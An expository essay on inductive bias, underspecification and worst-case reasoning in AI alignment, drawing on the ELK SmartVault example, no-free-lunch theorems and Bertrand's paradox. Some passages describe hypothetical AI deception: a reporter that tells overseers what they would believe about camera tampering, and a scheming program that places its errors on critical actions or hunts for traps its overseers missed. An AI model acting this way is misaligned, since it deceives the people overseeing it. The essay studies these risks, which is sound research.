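# Ignorance about inductive biases and adversarial selection of learned programs

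## What does training leave open, and why does anyone imagine an adversary?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its developers choose the general form of the function, gather examples of what they want, and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the examples. They do not write the rules for turning inputs into outputs. The trained network's input-output behaviour, together with the computation that produces it, is called a learned program.

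Many learned programs can match the same training examples equally well but behave differently on other inputs. A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these programs over others. For large networks, nobody can yet reliably predict which program that bias will lead to. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, deal with this ignorance by reasoning as if an adversary had picked the program. An obvious objection is that a training procedure isn't trying to harm anyone, and that not knowing what it will produce is a poor reason to expect the worst.

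### What the training data settle

Training needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones in the examples. Boston University's *NN I*, a set of course notes, gives the usual recipe: define the loss, make sure it is differentiable in the parameters, then use gradient descent to find good parameter values. For n examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the loss is typically an average:

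L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output on the i-th input, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. Because the loss is differentiable, we can compute its gradient ∇L(θ), which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Training a large network usually involves stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

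Only the n examples appear in that formula, so two parameter settings that give the same outputs on all n have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs. A fitting program is one that agrees with the training data or reaches equally low training loss, and modern networks have many. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), practitioners working on many tasks choose among architectures that can all reach arbitrarily low training loss.

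For example, suppose that three measurements, at x = 0, 1 and 2, all came out as 5. The flat line f(x) = 5 fits them, but so does f(x) = 5 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the formula gives 5 + 6c, which is 5 if c is 0 and 605 if c is 100. We can therefore get any prediction for x = 3 by choosing c, and the function will still fit the data perfectly.

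Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials in much this way to explain inductive bias. He adds to the loss a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so coefficients on higher powers of x are penalized more heavily. Every polynomial that fits the three measurements has a constant term of 5. The flat line has no other terms, so it has the lowest total loss of the polynomials that fit. One could instead forbid the higher powers, but Wilson prefers the penalty, which he calls a soft inductive bias. It ranks solutions that fit equally well without ruling any of them out.

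Somebody wrote down the preference in the polynomial example, but in a neural network much of it comes from choices that nobody made for that purpose. *Identity Crisis* (2019) examined this by training networks to reproduce their input, a task simple enough that the learned function could be inspected directly. A network trained on a single image can do this by copying whatever comes in (the identity function) or by always producing that one image (a constant function). Depth, initial parameter values and other settings determined where a network fell between the two. The paper called a formal understanding of inductive bias in deep networks elusive.

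Wilson is more confident. He argues that deep networks favour solutions that compress well, and that long-established theory then explains why the networks do well on new data. According to that theory, a program that fits the training examples and has a short description will, with high probability, have low error on fresh examples. But this guarantee applies only to examples drawn in the same way as the training examples, and other kinds of input matter for most of what follows.

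The difference can be large in practice. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The runs started from identical parameters and differed only in the random seed, which affected little more than the order of the examples and which parts of the network the procedure randomly switched off. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six models' word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest error there. Testing only on audiobooks would not have revealed these differences. A larger model of the same family, trained with three seeds, showed a smaller version of the same pattern (0.06 points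 against 2.66). This is an example of underspecification, in which models that satisfy the training objective equally well behave differently outside the training distribution. These runs adapted an existing model with fairly little data, so the size of the spread may not carry over to other systems.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, describes a hypothetical case in which the same gap would be dangerous, rather than a nuisance like a few extra transcription errors. An AI system operates a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no person can follow what they do in combination. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that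 the camera would record next. Humans judge such videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will look good.

A plan can produce a reassuring video without protecting the diamond. The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor correctly predicts the reassuring video, which it could hardly do unless its internal computation somehow represented the tampering. Information of this sort is called latent knowledge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting it. The first proposal is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an additional output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond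 is still in the room.

The reporter also needs training, and humans cannot supply correct answers for plans they do not understand. They therefore label easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is crude enough for a person to notice. They hope that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would pass this training. To define them precisely, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The first reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variables from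 the predictor's. It searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories that location falls under. The second, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

| Situation | "Is the diamond in the room?": direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
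| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image clumsily | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image beyond human detection | No | Yes | No |

The two differ only in the last row. They behave identically on the training set, so their loss is identical, and the authors write, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." They say the possibility that it finds the human simulator is enough to make them worried about the strategy, and they want either an argument that it will not fail or a different strategy. They largely set aside mistakes by the human labellers, which would make the loss favour the human simulator. If training produces the human simulator, plans that fool people get a clean report, and the system's search for good-looking plans can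 again select undetectable tampering.

A bias towards simplicity would favour honesty only if the direct translator were simpler than the human simulator. It seems to be, because the simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity for this reason, but they also describe a case in which the penalty backfires. The human model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the dictionary may grow. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room takes an elaborate translation, and at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler program. They concede that this example is not particularly realistic, though they find it plausible that translation is already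 complex for existing networks. So knowing the general direction of an inductive bias may not be enough. One would also have to know which program is simpler inside a particular network, possibly one that does not exist yet.

The problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same pair of reporters and proposes training language models under evaluators of varying quality so that they later answer as if to an ideal one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the training environment as a diagram of causes, decisions and rewards. Some variables are hidden from the developers, who therefore cannot directly reward correct answers about them. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.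 The theorem establishes that such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates its evaluators, but not how likely this is. It does not rule out strategies that use something other than behaviour, such as the network's internal computation.

### From ignorance to an adversary

People make different assumptions about what fills the gap the data leave. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, suggests that the machine will end up with one reporter or the other for inscrutable reasons, or by something like a coin flip. A fair coin would produce the direct translator half the time. Christiano and colleagues apply a much stricter standard, treating the bad case as though an adversary could bring it about. If a predictor could work the way they describe, a training strategy must not fail on it, "regardless of how likely that is".

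The reasoning that leads from ignorance to this standard has three steps:

1. Many programs fit the training data, and some of them would do harm on other inputs.
2. Nobody can say reliably which of the fitting programs training will select.
3. So one should treat the selection as an adversary's, made among the fitting programs so as to do the most harm.

The second step is a fair description of what we currently know. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways. The third step introduces a chooser with an aim, though the first two contain nothing about anyone's aims. How much that matters depends on what people who accept the third step mean by it, and there are at least three possibilities.

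Writers on alignment do not always keep the different motives for assuming the worst apart. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 essay that sorts these motives, admits that its author confused two of them until the day before writing it. The essay passes on Mary Phuong's suggestion to separate when to believe that things will go badly from when to concentrate effort on the worlds where they do. It also offers the practical test of asking what someone would say on hearing that their scenario is far-fetched.

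Someone making a forecast has to dispute the charge. A forecast is a claim about how likely training is to produce a given kind of program, for instance that the SmartVault's reporter will probably be a human simulator. It needs evidence about what training methods tend to produce, which could come from experiments, a theory of inductive bias, or a counting argument. A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a harmful program because more of the programs that fit the data are harmful than harmless. If a thousand representative training runs gave 990 direct translators, the SmartVault forecast would be wrong.

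The vault's owner could hear the same result and still be uneasy. She has to decide whether to rely on the reporter tonight. She may agree that a human simulator is unlikely and still post a guard, because the diamond is worth far more than the guard's wages. For her, the adversary is part of a decision rule. To defend that rule, she would need to discuss the stakes, the cost of precautions, and how she should choose when she doesn't trust any particular set of probabilities.

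A researcher designing a training strategy may have no decision to make about any vault, but can use the imagined adversary to find weaknesses in the strategy. In ARC's procedure, one side proposes a strategy and the other describes a program that would defeat it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones. The researcher can therefore agree that the scenario is far-fetched and still use the method. It is worth using if it leads to better training strategies, or to a clearer idea of why they fail, than the same effort spent on likelier programs would.

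## How do "any", "a typical" and "the worst" fitting program differ?

The forecaster, the vault's owner and the designer of training strategies might each say that training "could produce any of these programs" and mean something different. Notation helps to keep the meanings apart.

Let V be the set of fitting programs for some training set. The selection distribution Q gives the probability Q(f) that a particular training method will produce each program f in V. Runs of one method can produce different programs, as the six speech-recognition runs did. Q is a property of the method, as bias is a property of a loaded die, and people may not know either. The harm function h gives each program a number h(f), the harm it would do in use. A program is safe if h(f) is at most some tolerable level t, and harmful otherwise.

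### Four claims about one set

| Claim | In symbols | Does it depend on Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Some fitting program is harmful | h(f) > t for at least one f in V | No |
| Every fitting program is safe | h(f) ≤ t for all f in V | No |
| Expected harm is low | Σ Q(f)·h(f) ≤ t, summing over V | Yes |
| The greatest harm is low | max h(f) ≤ t over V | No |

"Every fitting program is safe" and "the greatest harm is low" are the same claim, because the most harmful program in V stays within t exactly when every program in V does. So a researcher who wants a strategy to be safe for any fitting program adds no pessimism by examining the worst one, where any failure would show up. A worst program doesn't always exist, though. For example, the curves 5 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) all fit the same three measurements, but their predictions at x = 3 grow without limit as c grows, so no finite bound on the error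 there can cover them all.

Predicting "the worst" fitting program is a much stronger claim than predicting "any" fitting program. The prediction that training will produce some program in V leaves Q entirely open, while predicting the worst program puts all the probability on that program, or on several that tie for worst. This is about as strong as a claim about a training method can be, and ignorance of Q cannot support it.

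The two are easy to confuse because expected harm cannot exceed the greatest harm, and equals it if Q puts all its weight on the worst program. A limit on expected harm that holds for every possible Q is therefore a worst-case guarantee, and someone can insist on one without expecting the worst program.

"A typical fitting program" most naturally means a program drawn from Q, but a claim about what such a draw usually produces differs from a claim about the average. Suppose that 999 training runs in 1,000 give a harmless program and the remaining one gives a program that does 10,000 units of harm. A typical program is then harmless, but expected harm is 10 units. If expected harm is E, a program with probability Q(f) can do up to E/Q(f) units of harm, so rare programs can be very harmful even when the average is low.

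In the SmartVault example, suppose V contains only the direct translator, with harm 0, and the human simulator, with harm 1. The greatest harm in V is 1 whatever the training method. The expected harm is the probability that training produces the simulator, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Eight functions that fit

*Learning From Data*, a set of Caltech course materials (Abu-Mostafa, 2012), has an exercise so small that we can list every fitting program. An input is a string of three binary digits, so there are eight inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. The training data label five inputs: 000 gets 0, 001 gets 1, 010 gets 1, 011 gets 0 and 100 gets 1. The other three inputs, 101, 110 and 111, have no labels. Each could be 0 or 1, so 2³ = 8 functions fit the data.

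The exercise leaves the true function unknown. To count errors, suppose the developers want parity, which outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s. Parity agrees with all five labels and gives 0, 0 and 1 on the unseen inputs. The table lists the eight fitting functions, their errors on those three inputs, and their probabilities under three selection distributions.

| Output on 101, 110, 111 | Errors | Uniform Q | Adversary | Q that favours parity |
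|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (parity) | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/14 |
| **Expected errors** | | **1.5** | **3** | **about 0.86** |

The errors in the second column add up to 12, so a uniform Q gives 12/8 = 1.5 expected errors. An adversary picks the last function, which makes 3 errors. If Q puts weight w on parity and divides the rest equally among the other seven functions, the expected number of errors is (1 − w)·12/7, or about 0.86 when w is 1/2.

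In all three cases, V is the same, every function listed has zero training loss, and some fitting function gets every unseen input wrong. The expected errors differ only because Q differs. A strong bias can also increase the expected number of errors. If Q put a weight of 1/2 on the last function instead of parity, and 1/14 on each of the others, the expected number would be about 2.14, which is worse than under a uniform Q.

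This example treats every error as harmful, but the developers might care about only one of the three inputs. If the only harmful error is outputting 0 on 111, four of the eight functions are harmful, all equally, so there is no longer a single worst program. A function that gets both 101 and 110 wrong is safe if it outputs 1 on 111. In this case, expected harm is 1/2 under the uniform Q, 4/14 (about 0.29) under the Q that favours parity, and 1 under an adversary.

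### Averaging over every possible problem

Abu-Mostafa asks which guess about the three missing labels agrees best with all eight functions that could be the true one. A guess earns 3 points for each function it matches on all three inputs, 2 for each it matches on two, and 1 for each it matches on one. Any guess matches one function on all three inputs, three functions on two inputs, three on one input, and one on none, so every guess scores 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12.

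This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem, a kind of result that David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with a person who predicts each morning, from the record of previous mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule, including the one that expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far, gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

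For functions with two possible outputs, the theorem in its simplest form is:

average over all targets f of [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2

The target f is the true function, S is the set of labelled examples, A is any learning algorithm and A(S) is the function that A produces from S. The average gives every target the same weight, so the label of each unseen input is in effect a separate coin toss. The labels in S therefore carry no information about it, and no algorithm can do better or worse than chance on average. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert's original paper, gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever method predicts them best. Choosing the method that predicts them worst beats cross-validation on "as many" targets as it loses on.

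The theorem averages over targets, the problems that might arise, while Q covers the programs that training might produce for one problem, so the theorem doesn't imply that training picks a fitting program at random. The two are easy to confuse because, in the eight-function example, a uniform distribution over either targets or programs gives 1.5 expected errors. If all eight targets are equally likely, even the Q that puts half its weight on parity does no better than 1.5, because parity is now usually wrong. If Q is uniform, the expected number of errors is 1.5 for each target separately. Neither assumption implies the other, and the theorem doesn't constrain which programs gradient descent favours.

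It also gives no reason to think that real problems are uniformly distributed. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that "in no sense" should anyone read the theorems as advocating such a distribution, which he treats as a tool for proving other things. His underlying result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with P(f), the distribution of the problems it is applied to. He also warns that the non-uniformity of real problems doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm, since a non-uniform distribution could suit one algorithm as easily as another.

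Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less willing to give the uniform distribution special status. They cite an analysis by Rao and colleagues, which equates it with a random universe in which learning is impossible, and they complain that Wolpert's 1996 paper left users of an algorithm to show that the true distribution suits them. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that all algorithms are equivalent. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't settle which distribution to use, and uniform distributions over programs raise further difficulties. On either view, an algorithm that works from data alone must have an inductive bias to do better than chance anywhere. Which bias a given network has is an empirical question.

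### Letting an adversary set the problem

Learning theory has another family of no-free-lunch theorems, in which the target is chosen to defeat the learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which states that every learner fails on some task where another learner would succeed. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises that textbook's theorem for a proof-checking system.

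The proof in Harvey's (2018) lecture notes, *Machine Learning Theory*, starts with any learning algorithm that is given at most half of the possible inputs.

1. Draw the target at random, with a separate fair coin for the label of each input.
2. Draw a test input uniformly from all inputs. With probability at least 1/2 it was not among the training examples.
3. If it was not, the algorithm knows nothing about its label and errs with probability 1/2. Its average error over random targets is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
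4. A set of numbers whose average is at least 1/4 must contain a number that is at least 1/4. So at least one particular target gives the algorithm an expected error of 1/4 or more.

From there Harvey derives that, for this target, the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The conclusion concerns a single bad target, but the proof finds it by averaging over all targets, without assuming that targets are random. A high average error guarantees that at least one target is bad, but we can infer almost nothing about the average from one bad target, however bad it is.

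The order of the choices also matters. The adversary chooses the target after the algorithm is fixed, so it can pick one on which the algorithm fails. A learner that always answers parity gets all three unseen inputs wrong if the truth is 1, 1, 0, and none wrong if the truth is parity. In alignment, the developers already have a particular target in mind, whether or not they can write it down, and the open question is which program training will produce. A learner that must fail on some target can still succeed on theirs.

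Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that critics call the uniform distribution a worst-case assumption for learning. In the example, a uniformly random target gives every learner 1.5 expected errors, but an adversary who sees the learner's answers before choosing the target can make all three wrong. The uniform distribution is the worst case when the adversary must commit to a choice before seeing the answers. A learner who then tosses a coin for each unseen label has 1.5 expected errors on every target, so the adversary cannot guarantee more than that.

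All of these results allow the target to be any function. If the developers know more than that, V may shrink enough to make a worst-case guarantee possible. Suppose they know that the right function is the parity of some subset of the three digits, and they restrict the learner to such functions. There are eight subsets, but the labels for 001, 010 and 100 show that every digit belongs to the right one. Only full parity fits, so "any", "a typical" and "the worst" fitting program are the same.

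A similar argument works for a larger finite class of N programs, given m training examples drawn independently from the distribution on which the program will run. A program that errs on more than a fraction ε of that distribution fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such program fits is therefore less than N·e^(−εm). With a billion programs, about 2,500 examples are enough to be 99% sure that every fitting program, including one picked by an adversary, errs at most 1% of the time.

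Counting programs this way is much less useful for a large network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2^(16 billion) settings, and the same calculation would require more than a trillion examples. Theories of the kind Wilson defends avoid this by giving simple programs more weight than complicated ones, which reintroduces the inductive bias. Even where the bound is useful, it limits only the fraction of errors, not where they occur.

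### How common, or merely possible?

Adversarial selection is the right model when something is searching for the worst option. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often apply it to a case where it doesn't belong. The model does fit when a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever humans look for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions is disastrous, the AI is looking for exactly those, and it will probably find one that the humans miss.

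Training is different because, as Shlegeris puts it, "SGD isn't trying to kill you". Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is guided by the training loss, which doesn't favor the more harmful of two programs that fit equally well. If rare harmful programs could get through training, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all", because a harmful program can act only if training produces it.

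Shlegeris contrasts this with a claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. Deceptive alignment, also called scheming, means behaving well in training as a means to goals the developers did not intend. Shlegeris reads the claim as being about what proportion of the programs training can find are schemers, and not as suggesting that training selects for them. If half of the programs that gradient descent might find were aligned, he says, the chance of survival would be 50%. Under adversarial selection it would be zero, since a single bad program among them would be the one selected.

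"How common" has to mean how probable under Q. In the eight-function example, seven of the eight fitting functions make at least one error. A uniform Q produces one of those seven with probability 7/8, while the Q that favours parity does so with probability 1/2. Counting the members of V gives the probability of a bad program only if training is equally likely to produce each one, and nobody knows whether it is. Shlegeris's point therefore turns the argument into one about Q, without showing that the risk is small.

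The chance of getting a harmful program also depends on the number of training runs. If a single run has a 1% chance of producing one, a hundred independent runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A developer who trains many systems can therefore be right to worry about an outcome that is unlikely in any single run, without assuming that an adversary selects the program.

### Where one program makes its mistakes

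The same distinction applies inside a single learned program. Suppose a program takes a million actions and gets one in 10,000 wrong, so it makes 100 errors. Suppose 100 of the million actions are critical, meaning that an error in any of them would be a disaster. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of disasters is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01. If an adversary places the errors, all 100 land on the critical actions and cause 100 disasters. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the expected number of disasters is 10,000 times higher with the adversary.

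Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. We would then need to know little more than the error rate, and it wouldn't matter where the errors fell. The case with 100 critical actions is not low-stakes, because those few decisions matter a lot.

Errors can cluster on critical actions without anyone intending it, because critical situations may be unusual and a program may do badly on whatever was rare in its training data. If it gets one critical action in 100 wrong, the expected number of critical failures is 1, a hundred times what it would be if the errors were randomly placed, even though the overall error rate can stay the same.

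A scheming program, on the other hand, could place its errors deliberately, provided that it can recognise the critical actions. This is where Shlegeris thinks worst-case reasoning does apply: a misaligned AI will look for whatever strategies its overseers have left open, so closing off some of them achieves little. Training can lack any harmful aim and still, with some probability, produce a program that has one. Let q be the probability that training produces such a program, and assume that otherwise the errors fall at random. The expected number of critical failures is then

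100q + 0.01(1 − q)

At q = 1% this is about 1.01, and the schemer accounts for nearly all of it. The two terms are equal when q is about 1 in 10,000. So q matters a great deal, as Shlegeris says, but one could ignore the adversarial case only if q were very small.

Testing is much better at measuring an error rate than at ruling out badly placed errors. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that random samples from a known distribution give a reliable estimate of a program's average performance on that distribution, however the program works. But the samples can't reliably show that the program is correct on every input, or how many inputs it fails on, because its errors may all be on untested inputs.

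Their proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails only on W consecutive inputs, placed at random among the 2ⁿ possible inputs. An evaluator who runs T tests hits one of those inputs with probability at most T·W/2ⁿ. If that is no more than 1/4, then at least three times in four the evaluator sees no failures with either program and cannot tell which one is being tested. With 40-bit inputs and a million tests, W can be as large as 274,877. The faulty program is hardly more complicated than the perfect one, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. A mild preference for simple programs would therefore not rule it out.

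The program fails on about 1 in 4 million inputs, so testing it on a random sample would correctly give a failure rate close to zero. Whether that is good enough depends on which 274,877 inputs it fails on. Wu and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears for some restricted classes of functions, such as parities of subsets of the digits. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests will usually expose a wrong one.

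## Does ignorance make all fitting programs equally likely?

Someone who finds the adversary far-fetched may want a more neutral assumption. If nobody knows which fitting program training will select, it seems natural to treat them all as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know nothing that favours one of them. In the eight-function example, the principle gives the uniform Q.

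Michael Huemer (2009) gives a good argument for the principle in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. He takes probability to measure how much reason a person has to believe something. If you had more reason to believe A than B, you would have grounds for preferring A. So if you have no grounds for preferring either, you must have equal reason to believe each. Huemer considers this close to true by definition, although it assumes that reasons come in amounts. If a stranger tells you only that he has a playing card in his pocket, 1/52 seems the right probability that it is the four of clubs.

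Dice make the principle of indifference look safer than it is, since we give each face a probability of 1/6 partly because we know that the die is a cube of even density. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, distinguishes this physical symmetry from a mere lack of reasons to favor any outcome, and he thinks the symmetry is the more reliable guide to probabilities. Nobody has found a comparable symmetry that makes training equally likely to reach every fitting program, so the case for a uniform Q would have to rest on ignorance alone.

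### Three answers about one chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem that shows how much the principle leaves undecided. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Each side of the triangle is 1/2 away from the centre, and chords get longer as they get closer to the centre. So the chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre. There are at least three ways to apply indifference:

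- **Endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle, each uniformly. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- **Distance from the centre.** Pick a direction, then pick the chord's distance from the centre uniformly between 0 and 1. The chord is longer than a side if the distance is less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
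- **Midpoint.** Pick the chord's midpoint uniformly from the area of the disc. It has to fall within a smaller disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The answers differ because a distribution that is uniform in one quantity is usually not uniform in another. For any distance d up to 1, the probability that the chord passes within d of the centre is d if the distance is uniform, d² if the midpoint is uniform, and (2/π)·arcsin d if the endpoints are uniform. All three formulas apply to the same set of chords, and "at random" doesn't determine which to use.

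In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel identifies two strategies for escaping the paradox. One is to say that Bertrand conflated several problems, each with its own correct answer. The other is to show that there is only one problem and supply whatever determines its answer. The first is appealing but doesn't help a forecaster much, because she can know the right answer for each way of drawing chords without knowing which way was used to draw this one.

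### Functions, strings and description lengths

The same thing happens with programs. Suppose a program will receive two unseen inputs and must output 0 or 1 on each, so it has four possible behaviours: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Developers store each program as a string of three bits, and all eight strings fit the training data. If a string starts with 0, the program outputs 00 whatever the other two bits are. If it starts with 1, the program outputs the last two bits.

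Five strings (000, 001, 010, 011 and 100) therefore produce 00, and each of the other three behaviours comes from one string. The probability of 00 is 1/4 if we are indifferent over functions, but 5/8 if we are indifferent over strings.

We could also be indifferent over description lengths. Call a function's description length the smallest number of leading bits that settles its output. A single 0 is enough for 00, while the other three functions need all three bits. Giving equal probability to the two lengths, and dividing it equally among the functions of each length, gives 00 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Suppose the developers want 00 and any other behaviour is harmful:

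| Equal probability for each | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| String | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Description length | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The same ignorance makes harm probable, improbable or as likely as not, and the probabilities also depend on a code that somebody chose. If strings starting with 0 produced 11 instead of 00, the uniform distribution over strings would give harm a probability of 7/8. "Indifference over description lengths" is also ambiguous. A common alternative halves a description's probability for each extra bit, which gives 1/2 to the description "0" and 1/8 to each of the four three-bit strings that start with 1. In this code, that happens to match indifference over strings.

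Real networks have a similar feature. If a unit's outgoing connection has weight zero, the unit has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function, much as the last two bits are free once a string starts with 0. A function that can be computed with few of the network's units can therefore have many more weight settings than one that requires them all. Treating all weight settings as equally likely would favour such functions, unlike treating all functions as equally likely.

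Indifference between programs is also not enough to determine their probabilities when the programs are defined by real-valued weights. There is no uniform distribution over all the real numbers, so one has to choose a range. One also has to choose the quantity to be uniform over, because a distribution that is uniform over a weight is not uniform over its logarithm or its square.

### Looking for the level that explains the rest

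Huemer accepts that the principle needs something more, and he proposes assigning equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. He counts causes as more basic than their effects, and the parts of a thing as more basic than the whole.

Huemer illustrates the problem with Sue, who has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above 66.7. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, her speed explains how long the trip took and not the other way round.

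Another of Huemer's examples is closer to machine learning. Someone has put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. He thinks the probability that the brain is in pain is 2.5%, because its mental state depends on its physical state. Treating pain, pleasure and neutrality as equally likely would give 1/3 instead. A network's behaviour depends on its weights in much the same way, so by Huemer's rule we should treat strings rather than functions as equally likely in the three-bit example, which gives 5/8 rather than 1/4.

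But the weights of a trained network also have causes, namely the starting weights, the training examples, their order and the update rule. If we trace the explanation back that far, we reach quantities whose distribution the developers already know, because they programmed the random number generator, though they don't know which final program each starting point leads to. Applying Huemer's rule consistently therefore means working out what the training method does, rather than assigning probabilities from ignorance.

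Huemer acknowledges that we may not know the most basic level. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising our probabilities if we discover a more basic one. He also says his rule doesn't settle every case, since sometimes neither description explains the other. Norton objects that if some fact makes one description the right one, a person who is ignorant enough won't know that fact either, so the paradox returns.

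### Learning from earlier runs

Huemer's second reason to care about the level at which we are indifferent is that some uniform distributions make learning from experience impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If each raven is either black or white, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour the 900 we haven't seen. If all of these are equally likely, the probability that every raven is black is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁷⁰, and the next raven is still as likely to be white as black, just as every possible value of an unseen label is equally likely in the no-free-lunch theorem.

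Now suppose that developers train the SmartVault's reporter repeatedly and can somehow check each result. The first i runs all give the direct translator. If we treat every sequence of results as equally likely, the probability that the next run also gives the direct translator is

(1/2)^(i+1) / (1/2)^i = 1/2

however large i is. Huemer would instead be indifferent about the underlying chance c that a run gives the direct translator, because the chance explains the sequence. The probability of i successes in a row is then the average of cⁱ over all values of c from 0 to 1, which is 1/(i + 1), and the probability of another success is

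[1/(i + 2)] / [1/(i + 1)] = (i + 1)/(i + 2)

After 98 direct translators in a row, this gives a 99% probability that the next run will produce one too.

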